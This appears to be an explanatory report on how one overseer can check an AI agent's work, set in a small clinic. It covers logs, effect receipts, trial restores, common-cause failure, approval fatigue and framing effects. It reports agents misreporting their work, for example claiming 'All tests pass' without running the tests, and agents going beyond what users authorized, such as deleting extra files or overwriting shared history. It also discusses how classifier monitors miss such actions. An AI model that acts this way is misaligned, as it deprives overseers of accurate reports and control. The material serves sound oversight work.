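Logs don't record things that should have happened but didn't. Suppose the administrator approves moving old scans to a slower disk that no backup job covers. The log will show that every backup job completed, but the old scans will have no backup copy. Also, if entries stop arriving, the log looks the same as it would in a week with little activity. A regular test entry, such as every hour, makes the gap visible.

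Logs are also more useful for explaining an accident than for preventing one. Three Mile Island had a data recorder that regulators had not required. The reactor's supplier had installed it temporarily and never removed it. The recorder preserved a great deal of information that was useful in the later analysis, but it did not help the operators on the morning of the accident.

### Receipts that confirm an effect

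A receipt ties one approved change to what that change actually did. The UT Austin slides call for one after every effect an agent has, with entries from three moments:

| Moment | What the receipt holds | For a deletion of old backups |
|---|---|---|
| Before | The exact change, its predicted effects and a way to undo it | 365 named files, 400 GB to free, a second copy kept for 30 days |
| During | Who approved it, and a fresh check that conditions have not changed | The administrator's approval; the same 365 files are still there |
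| After | The effects observed in the service concerned | The storage company's list is 371 files shorter |

In this invented case, the system deleted six more files than was approved. Even if it reported "old backups deleted as approved", the receipt would show the difference, because the last row comes from the storage company.

Ordinary code has to fill in the receipt, because a receipt written by the AI system would be another self-report. Someone must write that code for each kind of change, so a small clinic would probably do it only for the changes that are hardest to undo, such as deletions and wider permissions. A receipt also confirms only the effects that its designer thought to check. For example, it could confirm that the right 365 files were deleted but miss that one of them held a patient's only legible scan, because the code didn't check the files' contents. The slides teach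 this design to students but report no test of how well it works.

### Links from claims to evidence

Linking each claim in a report to the log entry behind it, which software engineers call a provenance record, can save an operator a lot of searching. A claim about an action, such as "I moved the scans", links to the entry for the move. A claim about an outcome should link to the test that supports it, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found cases with no such test. In one session the agent reported "All tests pass" when, according to the log, it had only searched through the test files and had never run the tests. Outcome claims made up 32% of the 20,641 claims in their sample.

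Claims that something did not happen made up another 5%. No single log entry can support a claim such as "I did not change the access settings". The operator has to search the whole log for such a change, and the reliability of the result depends on how complete the log is.

Links take the operator little effort to follow, but whoever makes them chooses what she sees. If the system picks the log entry, it may pick one that is real but irrelevant. Using another model to do the matching is risky too. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a model the claims that simple rules could not match, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model marked 66 of the claims as supported by the log, but the person checking found support for only 29 of those 66. They dropped that measure from their conclusions. They suggest a more useful display, which would mark every outcome claim that has *no* verifying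 action in the log, since the operator most needs to test those claims.

### Trial restores and random samples

The operator can also check results directly. In a trial restore, the administrator takes a copy of a file from the backup, puts it on a computer that the system doesn't run, and opens it. This tests every step from the original file to a readable copy, and she doesn't need to understand any of them. The check takes time and a spare computer, and she has to remove the patient data from that computer afterwards.

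If the system suggests a file, it will probably suggest one that its backups cover. If the administrator always picks the first patient in the alphabet, she learns little about other patients' files. She can avoid both problems by choosing at random from a list that the records system didn't produce. A list exported by that system leaves out any patient whose record it has lost. An insurer's billing statement doesn't have that gap, but it leaves out other patients, such as those who pay for themselves.

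If a fraction *f* of the files have no usable copy, the chance that *n* random restores include at least one of them is

*1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.*

With 5% of files affected, 10 restores have a 40% chance of exposing the problem. Repeating this weekly for four weeks, with new files each time, raises the chance to 87%. If only 1% are affected, the same 40 restores have about a one in three chance of exposing it. A run of clean restores is therefore decent evidence against a widespread fault but poor evidence against a rare one. If the administrator has reason to worry about a particular group, such as the scans she recently let the system move, she should sample from that group instead of relying on a random sample to include it.

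She can ask questions in the same way. "Which staff accounts did you close this month?" is a useful question if the payroll office has already told her who left. Because the system can't distinguish the questions she has other evidence for from the rest, checking some of its answers tells her something about all of them.

### How NASA keeps its reviewers independent

Some organisations create an institution to deal with this problem. NASA's *SWE-141*, a requirement in the agency's software handbook, requires independent verification and validation for its most important projects. Verification checks whether the software meets its specification, and validation checks whether it does what its users need. The rule covers human spaceflight, projects costing over $1 billion, and some smaller projects that carry high-priority payloads or are selected by a senior official.

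NASA requires the reviewers to be independent in three ways. Technically, they must have had no part in developing the software. Managerially, they answer to a separate chain of command and decide for themselves what to analyse, how, and when. Financially, the developers do not control the reviewers' budget. The managerial requirement avoids the fault in the clinic's dashboard, because the people under review don't choose what the reviewers look at. In practice the separation is incomplete, since the reviewers also negotiate their plan with the project. NASA warns that badly judged exceptions can compromise independence by narrowing the review or introducing conflicts of interest.

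This is expensive. NASA's *Katherine Johnson IV&V Facility* page lists more than 275 staff at the West Virginia site that houses the programme. Even so, reviewers concentrate on the riskiest parts of each project, and some eligible projects get no funding for a review and must pay for their own or obtain a waiver.

NASA's *Economic Output, Education, and More* credits the programme with closing 26 high-priority risks, with effects on 15 projects, in fiscal year 2022. The programme reported these figures on its own work, and without a comparison with similar projects that had no such review, the figures don't show how many failures the reviewers prevented.

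Thomas Pigford, a member of the Three Mile Island inquiry, argued in a supplementary view that inspectors would need enormous resources to do much of their own testing of construction work, and that careful auditing of the industry's tests was the only practical approach. He was probably right that inspectors could not repeat every test. But auditors who only read the industry's test records depend on the party they are checking, as overseers do when they rely on an AI system's own dashboard. Even auditors with little time therefore need to repeat a few tests.

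The clinic can follow the same principles even though it doesn't have the staff. The administrator decides what to check and doesn't ask the system to approve her list. The financial rule applies too, so if the system manages the clinic's subscriptions, it should not be able to cancel the log storage to save money.

### Two checks that fail together

Two checks that are each wrong one time in ten will both be wrong one time in a hundred only if they fail for unrelated reasons. When one cause makes several safeguards fail at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure. The beta-factor model is a simple way to estimate the effect of such failures.

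Let *p* be the probability that a check fails, which here means that it shows healthy backups when the backups are bad. Let *β* be the share of those failures that come from a cause common to both checks. Each check then fails from the common cause with probability *βp*, and from a cause of its own with probability *(1 − β)p*. Both checks fail if the common cause occurs, or if each happens to fail separately, so the probability is approximately

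*βp + ((1 − β)p)².*

With *p* = 0.1:

| Share of failures in common (*β*) | Both checks fail | With a third check of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

At *β* = 0.3, the pair fails at three and a half times the rate given by simple multiplication. The last column shows that a third check sharing the common cause hardly helps, because the failure rate stays at or above *βp*, which is 3% here, however many such checks are added. An administrator who already has two similar checks would do better to replace one with something different than to add another.

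Nobody has measured *β* for a clinic's backup checks, so these numbers are only an illustration. The model also treats every check as equally reliable, and it assumes that a common cause defeats all of them. Its practical use is to make the operator ask what could defeat both checks at once. The system's weekly report and its dashboard share nearly everything, so *β* is close to 1 and reading both adds almost nothing. A completion log and a trial restore share much less. They could still fail together if the administrator picks her test files from the backup program's own list, because a disk missing from the backup schedule would be missing from that list too. Picking from the billing statement removes that common cause at no extra cost. (A second reviewer who reads the same report raises the same problem.)

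### Testing "backups are healthy"

For an important claim, the administrator can list the evidence, starting with what the system controls least, and ask what each item would not show.

| Evidence | Where it comes from | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| "Backups are healthy" in the weekly report | The system | Anything the system left out or never checked |
| Seven green ticks | The backup program's entries, as the system selected them | Failed jobs with no row on the dashboard |
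| Completion entries in the separate log | The backup program | Disks that no job covers; damaged copies |
| Size of the stored copy | The storage company | Damaged contents; files missing from a large copy |
| One old scan, restored and opened | The administrator | Faults in files she didn't choose |

Looking up the size of the copy takes about a minute, and a sudden drop would be a good reason to investigate. But a drop wouldn't prove the claim false, because better compression also makes a copy smaller. The quickest check that could prove it false is to restore one scan from the disk that changed most recently. This might take five minutes, and if the scan isn't there, she can stop reading the system's explanation of why the backups are fine.

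A single missing scan is enough to refute "backups are healthy", but a successful restore shows only that this scan has a copy. She still learns far more from that than from another green tick, because the restore could easily have failed.

### Too much to read

Adding these records and measurements could give one person too much data to use. At Three Mile Island, having more independent signals made it harder to find the one that mattered. The Kemeny Commission found that over 100 alarms went off early in the accident, with no way to suppress the unimportant ones, and that some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. Craig Faust, one of the operators, told the inquiry, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel."

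Raw logs would do the same at the clinic. If each of the clinic's 40 weekly changes took 59 actions, like the typical coding session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, the log would grow by 2,360 entries a week, which nobody with 10 hours for the whole job will read. But only 0.3% of the actions in those sessions matched a pattern for commands that can't be undone, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. If the administrator filtered the log for such commands, she would have seven or eight entries to check each week at that rate. The filter would miss any harm that doesn't fit its patterns, and she would have to keep it outside the system's control.

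So she should store the full log in case she needs it, and read only a few measures each week. She might settle on five:

- whether the files she restored opened correctly;
- how many items on her own backup list had a failed or missing backup;
- how long a standard search takes from the reception desk;
- how many changes to settings the log contains, beside the number she approved;
- how many records staff reported missing or wrong.

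She picks these before she sees any results, and writes down what result would make her act. Otherwise she could easily explain away a bad number, as the shift supervisor did with the hot pipe. For changes to settings, she acts if even one was made without approval. All five concern things that patients or staff would eventually notice, or that would widen what the system can do without asking.

If the system learns that she always times the same search from the reception desk, work on search speed may improve only that search. Varying the search each week, like varying the files she restores, makes this harder. She should also treat any proposal that would change one of the five measures as a proposal to change what she can see of the system.

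If she spent an hour a week on these checks, she would have 13.5 minutes for each proposal instead of 15. She would lose mostly time spent reading text the system wrote, and she would gain facts that can show that text is wrong. If a restore fails, for instance, she should refuse every proposal that deletes anything until she knows why it failed.

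## Choosing which proposals the operator reviews

The administrator will probably read the last of the 40 proposals less carefully than the first, so giving each one 13.5 minutes probably doesn't make sense. This decline in attention over many approval requests is called approval fatigue, and an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026 suggests how severe it can be.

### People and software judging the same commands

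In manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user for permission before most commands that change files or reach the network. In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, allows or blocks each action instead of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the two modes.

The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.

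The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The gap is so large that no single flaw in the study is likely to explain it, but the study has several limits. The testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, though knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it gains if users accept fewer interruptions. Each session contained one obvious danger, so the study provides little evidence about subtle harm, such as a storage change that leaves old scans without a backup.

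The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret than the overall rate. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have had different tasks or habits from those who didn't, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the dangerous prompt's position.

A catch rate also means little without the number of false alarms, since a reviewer who refuses everything catches every danger. Anthropic gives no false-alarm figure for this experiment. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff, so indiscriminate blocking probably doesn't explain the 89%.

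In a harder test described in that account, Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user authorized, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, one user had asked Claude to clean up a pull request, which didn't authorize it to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic called auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes infrastructure, and repeated the advice to review such changes personally when it published the August experiment.

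Evidence from real use agrees with the experiment but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have given the agent different work. Also, a model graded the harm.

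In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant confirmation doesn't produce safe behavior. He objects that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about deliberate attacks. He gives the example of a harmless-looking instruction to download some files before running tests, where the download tool steals data, and he doesn't see how any version of auto mode could catch that.

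### What the testers added to the classifier

Having both people and the classifier check commands would be worthwhile if they made different mistakes. Anthropic reports that the classifier stopped 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers stopped 6 that the classifier allowed. The other entries in this table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier stopped it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
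|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester allowed it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier and human reviewers together stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The classifier alone stopped 89.0%, so human review added about 0.6 percentage points.

Part of the reason is that testers caught few of the commands overall, but they did even worse on those the classifier missed. They caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier also caught, but only 5.2% (6 of 116) of those it missed. If the two had failed independently, testers would have stopped 13.6% of those 116 commands, or about 16.

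Commands that got past the classifier therefore seem to have been harder for people to catch too, perhaps because the text looked more ordinary. This is a common-cause failure, which can also defeat two backup checks at once. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance if the sessions were independent. However, Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, and if there were only a few, one difficult command could account for much of the overlap.

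An inattentive person reading the same text as a classifier adds very little protection. The overlap doesn't show how much an attentive person with an hour and separate evidence would add. When a proposal affects a disk, the clinic's administrator can restore a scan from that disk, which might expose a fault that neither she nor a classifier could find in the proposal's wording.

### Why people stop noticing

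Approval prompts are repetitive, and the answer is nearly always yes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects this to dual-process theory, which distinguishes quick, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Routine decisions encourage quick thinking, and people don't easily switch to slow thinking in the middle of a task. In Anthropic's experiment, the dangerous command appeared in exactly the same form as the prompts testers had learned to approve.

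Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer at the clinic would approve 38 of 40 proposals, or 95%. The steps users take to avoid the prompts are better evidence. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned permission checks off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Users can still say no when a request seems worth reading, since they reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude presents.

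Rarity is a separate problem. In visual-search experiments, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets seldom appear. This low-prevalence effect matters for jobs such as baggage screening, where nearly every bag is safe. Reading a proposal differs from searching a picture, so the effect may differ in size in the clinic, but there is a simple reason to expect the same direction.

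Suppose a vague justification is five times as common in harmful proposals as in good ones. If half of all proposals were harmful, one with a vague justification would have a 5/6, or 83%, chance of being harmful. At the clinic, there are 2 harmful proposals for every 38 good ones, so a vague justification raises the odds of harm to 10 to 38, a probability of 21%. An administrator who rejects only proposals that are more likely harmful than not would reject the proposal in the first case and approve it in the second.

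The operator would be wrong to use the same threshold for every kind of change. A vague justification lowers the harm at which rejecting beats approving from 19 times the benefit of a good change to 3.8 times. That may not be enough to justify rejecting a new folder layout, but it easily justifies holding back a deletion of patient files.

Over months, the operator may also lose the skill to recognize a fault. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. As the machine does more of the work, the operator practices less and knows less about the machine's current state, yet she still has to take over when it can't handle a situation. An administrator who learned how a failing disk behaves by running the backups herself may no longer recognize one after two years of approving the AI system's diagnoses.

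Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents make this worse, and summarize the result as "oversight degrades the overseer." They cite research in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed that code was correct because it had passed its tests. Both shortcuts save effort but stop developers from practicing the judgment they need to supervise the agent.

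They also describe a possible feedback loop:

1. A tired operator approves proposals that are confident and easy to skim.
2. The developer treats her approvals as a sign of good work and trains the system on them.
3. The system produces more confident, easily skimmed proposals.
4. The operator has even less reason to slow down.

This loop can occur without anyone intending to deceive her, but only if the developer trains on approvals, so the clinic should ask its supplier whether that happens. Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a risk and don't show that it has happened. Their case for skill loss rests on other people's studies of related tasks, and none of the evidence they describe tracks one operator's catch rate over months of approving an agent's proposals.

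The clinic's response should depend on whether the problem is fatigue or lost skill. The fall in Anthropic's experiment happened within single sessions, which is too fast for loss of skill. A break might help with fatigue, but it won't teach an administrator to recognize a failing disk.

### How much review agents' changes receive

Public code projects give some idea of what happens when software can produce changes faster than people can read them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written for popular projects on GitHub. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, AI agents alone reviewed 22.7%, and people visibly took part in the remaining 15.9%.

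The 15.9% figure could understate how often a person looked at a change, because some developers read a change and accept it without commenting. It could also overstate how often anyone reviewed a change properly, because a comment as brief as "looks good to me" counted as taking part.

In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, human participation was almost identical, at 30.1% for agents' changes and 30.8% for people's, so the low figure doesn't show that people neglect agents' work in particular. But about 26% of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix an error, compared with under 2% on people's changes. Some of what looks like supervision in these records is therefore people directing the work.

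Review of AI-generated code also seems to take longer when it does happen. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. They also surveyed 239 practitioners about how they decide whether an AI-written change deserves their effort. Respondents looked for a limited scope, reasons that fit the project, evidence beyond automated tests, a contributor who answers questions, and someone who would take responsibility for the change afterwards.

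These conditions are sensible, particularly for sending an incomplete proposal back without reviewing it, but they are a poor guide to which proposals are safe. A human contributor who supplies careful reasons has usually spent time on the change, but an AI system can write equally careful reasons for a bad change with almost no effort. The administrator should decide which proposals to spend time on based on what each change could do to the clinic.

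### Fewer approvals or more engaging ones

Developers and researchers disagree about how to respond to approval fatigue. Some favor handing routine approvals to software, while others favor redesigning the work so that the person stays alert and skilled.

The argument for using software is that users who click through prompts or switch them off aren't reviewing carefully, so a classifier that misses one danger in nine can still be a large improvement. It also doesn't get tired, and it leaves people time for the decisions that need human judgment. Before auto mode existed, an engineer at the autonomous-driving company Nuro built a prototype that approved routine actions automatically about 90% of the time and sent anything sensitive to a person, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of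 its Claude apps, beyond the coding agent it had tested.

Against this, Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervision depends on abilities that people keep only by using them. If software handles everything routine, the operator sees only rare and difficult cases, with less and less sense of how the system normally behaves. They propose ways to keep her thinking:

- She records her own view before she sees the system's recommendation.
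- At high-stakes decisions, the software asks her what evidence would change her mind.
- She regularly does some of the underlying work without AI.
- She takes enforced breaks, or rotates between tasks.

The clinic can adopt most of these, but its only administrator has nobody to share shifts with. At the start of each month, she could diagnose one slow search herself before opening the system's explanation.

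One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorize an action within a plan that is still running. This difference makes the new task harder, but people may still be able to learn it. Anthropic's experiment gives no evidence that answering more prompts is enough to teach them.

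Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they point out that an explanation helps only a reader who still has the attention and skill to question it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a clearer display and found that it made people faster but not noticeably more accurate, which supports this caution.

The two approaches overlap. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend letting an agent act without approval within set limits, and automatically checking anything that needs no judgment. Anthropic also wants people to review high-stakes changes. Both would have the clinic's administrator read fewer proposals, but they differ on whether she will still be able to judge the ones she gets.

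Anthropic's experiment can't settle that, because it compared the classifier only with people answering a stream of prompts, not with people given a few important decisions and the time and evidence to make them. The evidence for taking routine prompts away from people is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular way of keeping them engaged. But most of the proposed exercises take little effort, so the administrator has little reason to wait for a trial before adopting one or two.

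### Sorting proposals by what they could damage

The administrator needs a rule for choosing which proposals get a full review. Four properties of a change are useful here.

The operator first reviews proposals that affect permissions or reporting, because these changes can keep her from learning about later faults. Anthropic applies the same principle in its classifier, whose default rules block an agent from disabling logs or changing its own permission settings.

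**Reversibility.** If the operator can undo a bad change completely, a mistake wastes some time and causes some inconvenience. She can't undo the deletion of the only copy of a file, or call back patient data that has left the clinic. Sometimes she can reverse a change but not its effects. She can reset an alert threshold in a minute, but that won't recover the backups that failed while the alert was silent.

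A change that reaches every patient's file deserves more attention than the same change to one folder. The scale Anthropic used to grade harm combines reach with reversibility. It runs from 0, for something like overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. Deleting rows from a live database is rated 7.

**Novelty.** The operator has no past results for the first change of its kind. Earlier approvals help only if they were for the same change, with the same target and limits. The classifier missed some cases because it treated approval of one action as consent to a similar one.

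With these properties, she can sort the week's proposals in five steps.

1. **Use the exact change.** Ordinary software reads the settings, files and accounts that a proposal would alter. It doesn't use the system's summary or its risk label.
2. **Select by effect on oversight.** Any change to permissions, standing instructions, logs, alerts or the weekly report gets a full review.
3. **Select by possible damage.** So does any change that she couldn't fully undo within a day, that affects all patients, or that sends data outside the clinic.
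4. **Select by novelty.** The first change of each kind gets a full review, as does a familiar one with a new target or a higher limit.
5. **Hold the overflow.** If too many proposals qualify, she leaves some until next week. Nothing takes effect while it waits, so she doesn't need to shorten her reviews to clear the queue.

Here is how the rules would treat five invented proposals.

| Proposal | Deciding property | Treatment |
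|---|---|---|
| Let the system edit the staff-account list without asking | Widens its permissions | Full review |
| Ring her phone after three failed backups, up from one | Reduces what she sees | Full review |
| Delete last year's backups | Irreversible | Full review |
| Move old scans to a disk the clinic hasn't used before | New target | Full review |
| Move another month of scans to that disk | None | Routine group |

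The fourth and fifth proposals show how the rules can fail. If no backup job covers the new disk, the first move is harmful, and so is every later one. A full review of the first move is her best chance to notice the problem. If she misses it then, the rules will treat the later moves as routine.

Rules that check only the text of a change can also miss harm that becomes visible only when a command runs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that automatic approvers can miss such harm. The operator should therefore fully review any proposal that runs a program whose effects the rules can't determine.

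### The clinic's hours under two plans

Suppose the administrator spends all 10 hours on proposals. (Setting aside an hour for independent checks would shorten every review by a tenth under either plan.) Under the equal plan, she gives each of the 40 proposals 15 minutes and catches 30% of the harmful ones. With 2 harmful proposals a week, she stops

*2 × 0.3 = 0.6 a week.*

Under the sorted plan, the rules pick eight proposals and she gives each an hour. She also spends an hour on each of two proposals drawn at random from the other 32. Assume that an hour-long review catches 80% of harmful proposals, because she has time to run a test and look up the log. If three quarters of the harmful proposals are among the eight, she stops

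*(1.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 2/32 × 0.8) = 1.2 a week.*

Over a year, she would stop about 64 of the 104 harmful proposals under the sorted plan and 31 under the equal plan. The 30% and 80% are invented. The 30% is set at about twice the testers' rate in Anthropic's experiment, assuming that 15 minutes with a proposal is better than a glance at a prompt.

The advantage depends on the quality of the sorting. Let *s* be the share of harmful proposals among the eight. The sorted plan then stops

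*2 × 0.8 × (s + (1 − s)/16)*

harmful proposals a week, where 1/16 is the chance that she randomly draws any particular proposal from the other 32.

| Share of harmful proposals among the eight | Stopped each week |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| 20%, as if she had picked the eight at random | 0.4 |
| One third | 0.6 |
| Three quarters | 1.2 |
| All | 1.6 |

The sorted plan beats the equal plan only if the eight proposals include more than one third of the harmful ones. Picking at random would include one fifth, so the rules have to do clearly better than chance. If an hour of review raises her catch rate to only 50%, less than she hopes, the eight must include more than 57% of the harmful proposals.

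This is why the operator can't rely on the system's own risk labels to sort proposals. When the system proposes a harmful change by mistake, it has probably misjudged the risk, and the same misjudgment would lead it to label the change "routine". If every harmful proposal were labeled "routine" and she trusted the labels, she would stop 0.1 harmful proposals a week, a sixth as many as under the equal plan. She can use a "high risk" label to add a proposal to the full-review group when there is room, but she should never remove one because it is labeled "routine".

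That leaves 30 proposals a week that she doesn't read. If three quarters of the harmful proposals are among the eight, the other 32 contain on average one harmful proposal for every 63 good ones. Rejecting them unread would therefore be better than approving them unread only if a harmful change did more than 63 times as much harm as a good change does good, up from 19 times. The rules have also removed the changes most likely to do lasting damage from this group, so each mistake should usually do less harm. An automatic check on the group could stop some of the remaining harm.

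The two random reviews stop very little harm themselves, but they help the operator check whether the sorting works. If it failed completely, so that both harmful proposals ended up in the routine group every week, she would find one about every 10 weeks. When she finds one, she should work out which property the rules missed, add it to them, and recheck similar changes that have already taken effect.

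## Reading one proposal without being led by its wording

One of the ten proposals that get a full hour this week has the title "Cut alert noise by 60%". The system chose that title, and the word "noise" makes the cut sound desirable. If the title were "Stop sending 30 warnings a month", the administrator would probably ask which 30. Both titles describe the same change to the alerts, so if her answer depends on which one she reads, that is a framing effect, a change in a decision caused by wording or presentation while the facts stay the same.

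### Lives saved and lives lost

The best-known demonstration comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people and choose between two programs for fighting it. One group read about lives saved, and the other about deaths.

| Wording | Sure program | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | "200 people will be saved": 72% chose it | A one-third chance that all 600 are saved, otherwise none: 28% |
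| Deaths (155 students) | "400 people will die": 22% chose it | A one-third chance that nobody dies, otherwise all 600 do: 78% |

The two sure programs are identical, and so are the two gambles. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point set by the wording. Saving 200 people feels more than a third as good as saving 600, so the sure program looks better, but losing 400 feels more than two thirds as bad as losing 600, so the gamble looks better.

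They found a related effect with guarantees. When the choice was between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $45, 78% took the $30. A second group chose between the same options in advance, knowing that a first stage would end the game three times out of four. Of these, 74% still took the "sure" $30, although their chance of getting it was 25%. When a third group saw the overall chances (25% for $30, 20% for $45), only 42% chose the $30. A promise such as "if the main disk fails, this setting guarantees full recovery" has the same structure, so the administrator should ask how likely the whole chain of events is.

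Later studies have replicated the disease result, though often with a smaller effect. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* calls it a reliable finding, reported in hundreds of papers. In *Online panels in social science research*, 73.7% of workers on the task marketplace Mechanical Turk chose the sure program when they read about lives saved, and 41.0% when they read about deaths. The gap was 33 percentage points, compared with 50 in the original study.

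Critics reasonably object that the two versions may not state the same facts. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, and a reader could take it to mean *at least* 200. Several earlier experiments found that the effect disappeared when both options were fully described. In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) tested this on 1,697 American adults, with scenarios about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the usual incomplete wording, 23.8% took the gamble in the gain version and 47.5% in the loss version. With complete descriptions, the figures were 25.0% and 34.9%, less than half the original gap.

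DeKay also varied which half of each option people read. In terms of the disease problem, some read that one program would save 200 people for certain and the other had a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Only 11.3% took the gamble. Others read that 400 people would not be saved under the first program and that the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 62.0% took the gamble. Both descriptions are true of the same two programs, and both are worded in terms of saving. Leaving out half of the facts changed choices about five times as much as switching between complete gain and loss descriptions. An operator with limited time should therefore check what a proposal omits before she worries about its tone.

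These were hypothetical choices between options with equal average outcomes, so people had little besides the wording to go on. Wording probably matters less when one option is plainly worse. But a harmful proposal may not look plainly worse until the operator has checked it.

### Defaults, first numbers and deadlines

A default is what happens if nobody chooses otherwise. The clinic's main default is safe, because an unanswered proposal waits. But proposals can contain smaller defaults. For example, the system might write, "I will keep access logs for 30 days unless you prefer another period." The administrator can accept 30 days with one click, but to choose another period, she has to think of a number and a reason.

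The proposed 30 days can also act as an anchor, a first number that pulls later estimates toward it. The administrator may feel that 30 days is short and ask for 60, even though complaints about who opened a patient's file can arrive a year later. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites earlier research in which people made better decisions if they saw an AI system's recommendation only after deciding for themselves. She can avoid the anchor by writing down her own number before she opens the proposal.

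A single recommended option makes the alternative look like doing nothing. If searches are slow and the only proposal is to delete old scans, rejecting it seems to mean accepting slow searches. She can usually think of at least one other option, such as deleting only duplicates, and compare the proposal with that. (The system's control over which options she sees at all is a larger problem, which shows up across many proposals.)

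A claim of urgency is a claim about what will happen and when, so the reviewer can check it. For example, the system might write that it must clear the disk before the weekend. If the disk is 91% full and filling by half a percentage point a week, it has about 18 weeks left. The check takes a minute, and here it removes the reason to hurry. This advice is common sense, not an experimental result.

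### Explanations make wrong advice persuasive too

A proposal usually comes with reasons. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2020) tested whether an AI system's explanations help people spot its wrong answers. It used three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. Each condition had around 100 participants. Some saw the AI system's answer and how confident it was, and others also saw an explanation.

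On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI system 84%. People who saw its answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also got an explanation reached 88%. Adding the explanation made no measurable difference on this task or the other two. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more willing to agree with the system whether it was right or wrong, which raised their accuracy when it was right and lowered it when it was wrong.

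The logic questions show how easily this can happen. The researchers needed explanations for wrong answers as well as right ones, so one of them wrote a short argument for every option, in the same tone. Both people and language models can produce a reasonable-sounding case for a wrong answer on request.

Explaining the two most likely answers, instead of only the recommended one, made people less inclined to follow the AI system when it was unsure, but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy. The participants also learned after each review whether they had been right, which should have taught them when to distrust the system. But an administrator may wait months to learn that an approval was a mistake.

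### Deciding before seeing the advice

If people accept explanations without examining them, an interface could make them think first. Designers call features that do this cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca and colleagues compared three of them in an experiment with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI system gave advice that was right 75% of the time. In one design, people made their own choice before they saw the advice. In another, they waited 30 seconds for it, and in the third, they had to ask for it.

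The results on the questions where the advice was wrong were striking:

| What participants had | Picked the right ingredient | Followed the wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 49% | – |
| Advice with an explanation | 8% | 64% |
| Advice with a forcing design | 27% | 48% |

Forcing people to think made up for less than half of the loss caused by the bad advice. Across all questions, right and wrong advice together, the forcing designs did no better than plain explanations. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait.

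The benefits were also uneven, with people who enjoy effortful thinking gaining more. When the advice was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked least. In a later test reported in *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Deciding first takes the administrator very little effort, so it is worth doing, but she shouldn't rely on it alone.

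### When research makes a wrong answer more convincing

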